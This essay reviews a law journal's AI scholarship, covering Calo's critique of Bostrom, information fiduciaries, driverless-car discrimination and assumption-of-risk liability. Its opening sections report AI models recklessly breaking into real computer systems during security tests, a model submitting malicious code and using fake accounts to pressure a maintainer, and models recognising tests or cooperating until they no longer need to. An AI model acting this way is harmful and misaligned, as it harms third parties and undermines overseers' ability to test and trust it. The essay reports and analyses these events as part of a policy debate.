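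Events in 2026 give a little evidence on this question. Anthropic, Google and Meta acknowledged that some of their models had entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests. In Anthropic's four cases, the models had been told that their surroundings were simulated, but a faulty setup had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that the targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in those cases.

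Bostrom's mechanism partly fits this behaviour, because the models did harmful things as a means to an assigned end. But hacking was the assignment, and the models had false information about where they were. The incidents are examples of overreach on a task and are not evidence that a model was collecting power for a purpose of its own.

### Can a clever system have a stupid goal?

Bostrom's best-known example is an AI that destroys the world to make paperclips. Calo sees some appeal in the general worry, since computers do what people tell them rather than what people want. But he doubts that a system could be so primitive that it blindly pursued one arbitrary goal, yet advanced enough to outwit all of humanity.

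Bostrom would reply that only the system's goal is primitive. The imagined system may understand that its makers never wanted the planet turned into paperclips, but it has no motive to act on that knowledge. Calo mistakes the system's indifference to its makers' wishes for a failure to understand them.

A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute illustrates the difference on a small scale. In July 2026 a Claude model with its cyber safeguards off submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce how often it attacked. Yet when the institute asked it separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested,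 so it is hard to tell how much they had improved.

A stronger form of Calo's doubt is based on how people adopt technology. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor present it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They imagine a robot whose owner tells it to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owner would switch it off and have it redesigned. A system with no common sense would fail many small tests like this before anyone trusted it with an important decision.

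This works well against a machine that misunderstands, but less well against one that understands the test and behaves until it no longer has to. Bostrom anticipated this, warning that an agent might cooperate only as long as cooperation served its goal. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but consider deception an engineering problem. Engineers can examine a model's internals, use AI to detect deception, and add protections outside the model, such as secure infrastructure and human approval of consequential decisions.

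The 2026 incidents support both sides. Testing revealed them, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor expect developers to find faults. But they also assume that early tests happen where mistakes do little damage, and some of these tests reached real computers by accident.

### Does Bostrom contradict himself?

In a footnote, Calo tries to catch Bostrom in a paradox. Calo writes that Bostrom has argued we probably live in a computer simulation created by our distant descendants. But if AI is going to kill everyone, there will be no descendants to create the simulation. Calo concludes that Bostrom must be "wrong about something".

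The footnote misstates the argument. Bostrom's 2003 paper, "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?", concludes that at least one of three things is true:

- Humanity will very probably die out before it can run detailed simulations of its ancestors.
- Civilisations that reach that stage will almost never run many of them.
- We are almost certainly living in one.

In "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?", Bostrom argues that at least one of three propositions is true: humanity will very likely go extinct before reaching a "posthuman" stage, posthuman civilizations are very unlikely to run many simulations of their ancestors, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. He doesn't claim that the third is correct. Extinction by AI would be one way for the first to come true, so his simulation argument is compatible with his warnings about AI.

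The paradox would fail even if Bostrom were sure that we live in a simulation. The people who built it would have survived their own history, but that wouldn't guarantee that the people they simulated would survive. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom combines the two subjects and suggests that a superintelligence might behave differently if it suspected that it was in a simulation.

### From an attack to extinction

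Calo found deliberate misuse more worrying than a runaway machine. He imagined people using AI to compromise nuclear security, destabilise markets or incite violence with targeted misinformation. But he thought the path from such misuse to the end of humanity was narrow and "for now the stuff of graphic novels".

Critics now tend to mention biology, which is not among Calo's examples. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, names biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk. The concern is that AI could give a small group the knowledge to make a dangerous pathogen, which, unlike a market crash, spreads by itself.

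Even so, a group would need more than knowledge. It would have to obtain materials, make the pathogen work and release it, and the disease would have to spread despite every public health response and reach isolated populations. Each step is a chance to stop or limit the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor want defences at these later points, and say that biological risks are best addressed when people try to buy or order what they need. They doubt that developers can train a model to refuse all harmful requests, because the harm often depends on context that the model lacks, such as whether a persuasive email is marketing or the first step in a fraud. They leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission when the subject is the use of force.

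Cyberattacks are the best test so far of what happens when malicious people get capable AI, and the results have been serious but far short of extinction. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026. It said they were faster and cheaper versions of familiar attacks, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

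Calo's claim therefore holds up if it is only about extinction. It is a weaker reason for governments to ignore the danger, because an engineered epidemic could kill millions of people without ending humanity, and many of the same precautions would apply to an epidemic of either scale.

### Does the subject crowd out others?

Calo considered opportunity cost his strongest argument. Money and attention are limited, and AI was already causing problems. He quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who says the trouble with computers is that they are too stupid and have already taken over the world. The information scientist Solon Barocas had warned that spending energy on a remote threat could bring an "AI Policy Winter."

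Others have since made the same complaint. *Big bang, low bar*, which responds to some of these critics, cites a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim, which they trace partly to an article Calo wrote with Kate Crawford in 2016. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

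As one would expect, the headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
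|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If existential risk were a distraction, these numbers should be negative. Only one is, and it narrowly misses statistical significance after adjustment for the number of hypotheses (p = 0.051). It also did not reappear in the larger third study. The only result that is clearly significant after adjustment is an increase, of 0.18 in the first study. Whichever headlines they had read, participants in the third study also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

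This is good evidence against the idea that scary headlines make the public forget about bias or jobs. But Calo was mostly concerned about policymakers and research funding, and five headlines in an online survey can't show how legislatures spend their time or how foundations spend their money. Lawmakers have at least not lost interest in AI. Narayanan and Kapoor count 700 AI-related bills in American state legislatures in 2024, the year after the extinction statement, and dozens passed. Nobody can say whether the warnings displaced other bills or helped create that interest, because nobody knows what would have happened without them.

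How much attention a remote risk deserves also depends partly on its probability and how many people it could kill. If AI had a one in 1,000 chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected loss would be eight million lives, which is more than the toll of most present harms. But nobody knows the real probability, and even if the expected loss is large, another conference or research grant might not reduce it.

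Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment (disaster from an AI acting against its developers' or users' intentions) a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research could help determine whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth, until better measurements settled whether it would. By that reasoning, the risk is worth studying even for people who expect it to be zero. Narayanan (2026) puts a condition on his own scepticism in *What will be left for us to work on?* He thinks the normal-technology view is correct unless the trend breaks, for instance through recursive self-improvement.

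Asked in 2023 why society can't deal with both kinds of risk, Calo said that it could in theory, but that in practice dealing with one takes away from dealing with the other. This argument is least convincing when the same measure helps with both. For example, the primer recommends better access for outside researchers for the sake of accountability, and that access would help people look for both bias and dangerous behaviour in a model. The argument is more convincing when the remedies differ, since money for studying deceptive models doesn't help a truck driver who has lost a job.

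Calo also predicted that action on extinction would consist of vague white papers, workshops led by "speculative philosophers", and donations to sympathetic computer science labs. The voluntary White House accord goes further by including outside audits, but his suspicion that the industry would end up with rules it could easily accept is still reasonable.

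## What has the journal published on AI since 2017, and how much influence has it had?

AI companies can also challenge rules in court, a tactic that Jack Balkin (2018) of Yale Law School examined in the issue after Calo's primer. His essay, *Free Speech in the Algorithmic Society*, grew out of a lecture he gave at UC Davis in March 2017 and covers free speech, which Calo's primer mostly left out.

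Balkin expects companies to argue that a business that scores loan applicants is only collecting, analysing and passing on information. They would say that this information is speech protected by the First Amendment, so a law restricting what the business does with its data would be unconstitutional. He compares this to how industrial companies in the late nineteenth century used the constitutional idea of freedom of contract to resist regulation.

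Kaminski had asked whether an AI system's output counts as protected speech. Balkin finds that question interesting but less important, because someone uses every robot or algorithm to make decisions about other people. Like Calo, he thinks fear of machines escaping human control distracts from this. He writes that "Big Data is people," adapting a line from *Soylent Green*, a 1973 film in which a popular food turns out to contain human beings.

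### Companies that owe their users loyalty

A fiduciary is someone whom the law requires to act loyally towards a person who depends on them. Doctors and lawyers are the usual examples. They learn sensitive things about their clients, who have to trust them because they can't easily check the quality of the work. A state can forbid a doctor to reveal a patient's illness, even though revealing it would be speech. Balkin argues that the state has more freedom to regulate information exchanged within a relationship of trust because it is not part of public discourse.

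He argues that internet providers, search engines and social media platforms are in a similar position. They know a lot about their users, who know little about them, and they encourage people to trust them with more information. Balkin calls such companies information fiduciaries. If he is right, a government can limit how they collect, use and sell personal data without violating the First Amendment. He had developed the theory in the same journal two years earlier, in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016).

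Balkin thinks Facebook should owe its users less than a doctor owes a patient. Selling the use of personal data pays for many online services, whereas doctors earn their living in other ways. Platforms also want people to say as much as possible in public, and nobody expects a search engine to look out for their health. The main duty he would impose on companies is not to act like con artists, who win people's trust to get information and then use that information against them.

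Suppose a map app learns that someone visits a cancer clinic every week. The person wants the app to use that fact to suggest a faster route. Selling it to an insurer that then raises the person's premium would be a betrayal. It is less clear whether Balkin's standard would let the app use it to show ads for wigs or unproven remedies, because advertising pays for the free map.

Khan and Pozen (2019) focus their criticism on this kind of business in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. They agree that the large platforms do harm and that the law should intervene, but they doubt a duty of loyalty can do much about companies that dominate their markets and make money from pervasive surveillance. They also fear that adopting the idea would make lawmakers complacent and lead them to give up on stronger regulation.

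Khan and Pozen say that the proposal would solve only a small part of the problem, and could do so only by "undercutting directors' duties to shareholders", by damaging the basic principles of fiduciary law, or both. The LPE Project's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* quotes this dilemma and then replies to it. The concern about shareholders is partly about Delaware law, which governs many large American companies.

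The shareholder half of the dilemma is weaker, because directors already have to obey laws that reduce profits, such as limits on pollution, and a statute creating duties to users would be another such law. The other half is harder to answer. A doctor who earned most of her income by selling access to her patients would not seem very loyal, even if she never lied to them. Balkin avoids this problem by asking less of platforms than of doctors, but he thereby concedes much of Khan and Pozen's argument that the duty would change little.

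Balkin restated his theory in 2020. In the abstract, which the blog post *Fiduciaries* (2020) reproduces, he bases the duty on people's growing dependence on companies that use data to predict and control what they do. That description arguably fits AI chatbots better than the search engines Balkin started with, since people tell chatbots things they might otherwise tell a doctor or lawyer.

### Harm to people who never signed up

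A duty of loyalty depends on a relationship, and many people affected by an algorithm, such as job applicants rejected by an employer's software, have none with the company that uses it. Balkin proposes "algorithmic nuisance" for these cases, by analogy with the law that lets people sue over a neighbour's smoke or noise. A polluting factory makes strangers bear some of the harm from its business, and Balkin thinks a company can do the same with automated judgments that restrict people's opportunities or expose them to surveillance and manipulation.

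Balkin is more interested in algorithms that are reasonable for the company using them than in badly made ones, which ordinary negligence law can deal with. An employer might have 50 vacancies and 1,000 applicants, 300 of whom could do the job. Software that picks 50 good candidates serves the employer well, even if it wrongly labels the other 250 as unsuitable. But if other employers buy the same software or the scores it produces, the same 250 people may be turned away everywhere. Balkin calls this a cascade of judgments, because each score can feed into the next decision.

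In his view, the First Amendment would not protect the employer, because the law would regulate discrimination and manipulation rather than the exchange of information. In practice, it is hard to decide how much of this harm is too much. Unlike smoke, the harm is difficult to measure, because a rejected applicant may never learn that a score was responsible or what would have happened without it.

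The rest of the essay is about who controls speech online. Older free speech law mostly concerned a government and a speaker. Balkin adds the private companies that own the networks and platforms, and argues that governments now press these companies to restrict speech on the government's behalf. For instance, a state might make a platform liable for its users' posts, which gives the platform a reason to delete lawful posts as well as unlawful ones. He therefore wants courts to keep protecting speakers from the state while letting the state limit the power of platforms.

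### Cars that make the same choice every time

The journal also publishes shorter work in an online companion, UC Davis Law Review Online. UC Davis School of Law announced its launch on 27 January 2017, the first day of the symposium. It takes essays, responses, replies and book reviews of under 15,000 words. Law students elsewhere can't submit work, and UC Davis students can do so only if they are on the journal's staff. Technology is only one of its subjects, and it has also published essays on immigration, cannabis and California's ballot initiatives.

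*Three Types of Structural Discrimination Introduced by Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, 2018) is an essay on what driverless cars should do when a crash is unavoidable. Liu, then at the University of Copenhagen, was responding to writers who treated this question as a version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people.

The bystander in the trolley problem has nothing to gain from either choice, but a car's passenger wants to survive and its manufacturer wants to sell cars. Liu argues that the question is then no longer how to do the least harm, but which pedestrian the car could hit with the least harm to its passenger. The philosopher Patrick Lin had pointed out that a car designed to protect its occupants might hit the lightest object, which would put children at greater risk. Liu wants pedestrians to have a say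 in the rules, and compares this to asking the workers on the trolley tracks what they think.

Liu credits Lugar Sungil Choi, a student and the journal's senior online editor, with elaborating this part of the argument. So student editing can improve an article's substance as well as its footnotes. The editors still missed an error in one footnote, which places a fatal crash in "Tempe, Florida" instead of Tempe, Arizona.

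Liu's next concern is what happens when many cars follow the same rule. Lin had imagined a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. The helmeted rider is more likely to survive, so a car that minimises harm would hit the person who took more care. Someone might defend that choice in a single crash, but over 1,000 such crashes, a fleet with this rule would hit 1,000 helmeted riders, while human drivers reacting more or less at random would hit about 500.

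The manufacturer doesn't have to write the rule deliberately. Liu notes that cars could learn similar behaviour separately if they had similar goals and faced similar conditions. This makes a legal challenge difficult because American constitutional law usually requires proof that someone intended to discriminate. A machine has no intention in that sense, and each decision may look justifiable.

Liu then imagines deliberate discrimination. A manufacturer could issue an "immunity device" that signals cars not to hit its owner. Society might begin by giving one to a few people it especially valued, such as Nobel laureates. Others would want the same protection. Because a car can't avoid everyone in an unavoidable crash, the devices would need ranks, and the car would hit the person with the lowest rank.

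The last kind of discrimination Liu predicts is physical. Cities may alter their streets to suit driverless cars, which could restrict some people's access to public space. For example, a fence that keeps pedestrians off a fast road might reduce crashes but also cut a poor neighbourhood off from its shops.

Unavoidable crashes are rare, and engineers expect them to become rarer. Liu answers this objection by saying that nobody can eliminate them, but a better answer is that the argument about identical cars doesn't depend on dramatic choices between victims. If a fleet's cameras are slightly worse at recognising people in wheelchairs, every car will have the same weakness, and the same people will bear the extra risk on every street. Balkin describes a similar problem in hiring, where a tolerable error becomes serious because everyone repeats it. The immunity device is a much more speculative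 worry.

### Did the user accept the risk?

Sean Chamberlain's Note *Risks Not Assumed*, which the journal published in June 2026, takes up a narrower question that courts could face soon. Some people have suggested that AI developers could use the defence of assumption of risk, which lets someone avoid liability because the injured person accepted the danger. Chamberlain argues that courts should refuse to apply this defence.

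Plaintiff Magazine's *Appellate Reports and cases in brief* summarises a California case that shows how the defence works. Carolyn Gregory was a paid carer for Lorraine Cott, who had Alzheimer's disease. While Gregory was washing a knife, Cott bumped into her and reached towards the sink. Gregory dropped the knife while trying to restrain Cott and was badly cut. She sued and lost at every level, including the California Supreme Court. Under a rule called primary assumption of risk, the Cotts owed her no duty to prevent this kind of injury, because she had been hired to manage such behaviour.

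Secondary assumption of risk applies when the defendant does owe a duty but the injured person knowingly faced the danger. Suppose a host leaves a knife sticking out of a drawer, and a guest sees it but reaches past it. In California, a jury would divide the blame. If it held the guest 30 percent responsible for a $100,000 injury, the guest would receive $70,000, whereas Gregory received nothing. A person can also give up the right to sue in advance, usually by signing a waiver, although courts don't enforce every waiver.

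Chamberlain objects that the defence would let AI developers escape liability and leave victims with nothing. He argues that AI is so new that many people don't know its dangers, and that using the defence here would exceed its established limits and revive an older, harsher version. He isn't calling for an end to AI development, and he accepts that developers can limit their liability in other ways.

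His conclusion is convincing for most victims. A pedestrian hit by a driverless car has not agreed to anything. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice chose to use the chatbot but, unlike Gregory, did not have the job of managing the danger. The developer also has far more control over its product than Cott had over her illness. A security tester paid to provoke a dangerous model would be a closer match for Gregory, and the defence might reasonably apply there.

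The argument that users don't know the risk is less durable. Chatbots already carry warnings that they make mistakes, and as more users learn about the risk, developers will find it easier to say that users knew about it. In California, though, that would normally reduce the user's damages instead of ending the lawsuit. The main ways a developer could escape liability entirely are waivers and rulings that it owed no duty, so Chamberlain's case matters most there.

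California has already barred a related defence. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved that October, added a section on AI to the state's civil code. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. But the section, which FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* reproduces, expressly preserves "any other affirmative defense", as well as evidence that someone else was partly at fault. A delivery company therefore can't blame its robot's independent decision, but it can still argue that the injured person accepted the risk, which leaves Chamberlain's question to the courts.

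### How far the work has travelled

Calo posted a 30-page draft of the primer online on 9 August 2017, under the title "Artificial Intelligence Policy: A Roadmap". The abstract circulated on a mailing list at the Polytechnic University of Turin. The journal published the essay in December with "Primer" added to the title. On 12 November 2018 the University of Bologna Law Review reprinted the essay, which is mostly about American policy, under the longer title.

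A reprint shows that another journal's editors thought the essay useful to their readers, not that a government used it. Calo's influence is also hard to attribute to this one essay, because he was writing, speaking and advising on AI policy elsewhere. For example, the distraction claim that Hoes and Gilardi tested came partly from an earlier article.

There is better evidence that Balkin's idea reached lawmakers. The Open Markets Institute's *"Information Fiduciaries" Idea Won't Fix Platform Monopolies* reports that a group of Democratic senators introduced a bill drawing directly on it in December 2018, and that Mark Zuckerberg later appeared to endorse it in an interview. The institute, which employed Khan as a fellow, opposed the proposal, so it had little reason to exaggerate the idea's success. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later, but the Harvard Law School Forum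 on Corporate Governance's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2020) reports that by 2020 the idea had bipartisan support and was being considered in federal and state privacy proposals.

Even here, not all the credit belongs to the journal. Balkin also promoted the idea outside law reviews, including in a 2016 article for *The Atlantic* with Jonathan Zittrain, and a senator's staff could have found it there. Zuckerberg's apparent approval might mean that the idea was persuasive, or that Khan and Pozen were right that it would place little burden on Facebook.

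Teachers and other scholars have also used Balkin's work. *Governing Digital Technology*, an open casebook on H2O, assigns 22 pages of the 2016 article. A review on Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend new scholarship, praised the 2018 essay before the journal had published it.

Citation counts are an imperfect measure of influence, especially in law reviews, where authors are expected to support almost every statement with a footnote. Of the first 45 footnotes in Balkin's 2018 essay, 25 cite his own earlier work. That is reasonable for an author developing a theory over several articles, but self-citations could raise his citation count without showing that anyone else had read him.

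A citation can also come from a critic, or have little to do with what the cited work argues. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) disputes the common view that fast technological change requires equally fast lawmaking. It mentions the 2017 symposium for having "future-proofing" in its title, alongside more recent collections from law reviews at Harvard, Yale, Chicago and Columbia. But neither Chander nor Calo had called for a rush of new laws.

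A later change in the law also does not show that a scholar caused it. *Carpenter*, for example, was already before the Supreme Court when Calo questioned the third-party doctrine.
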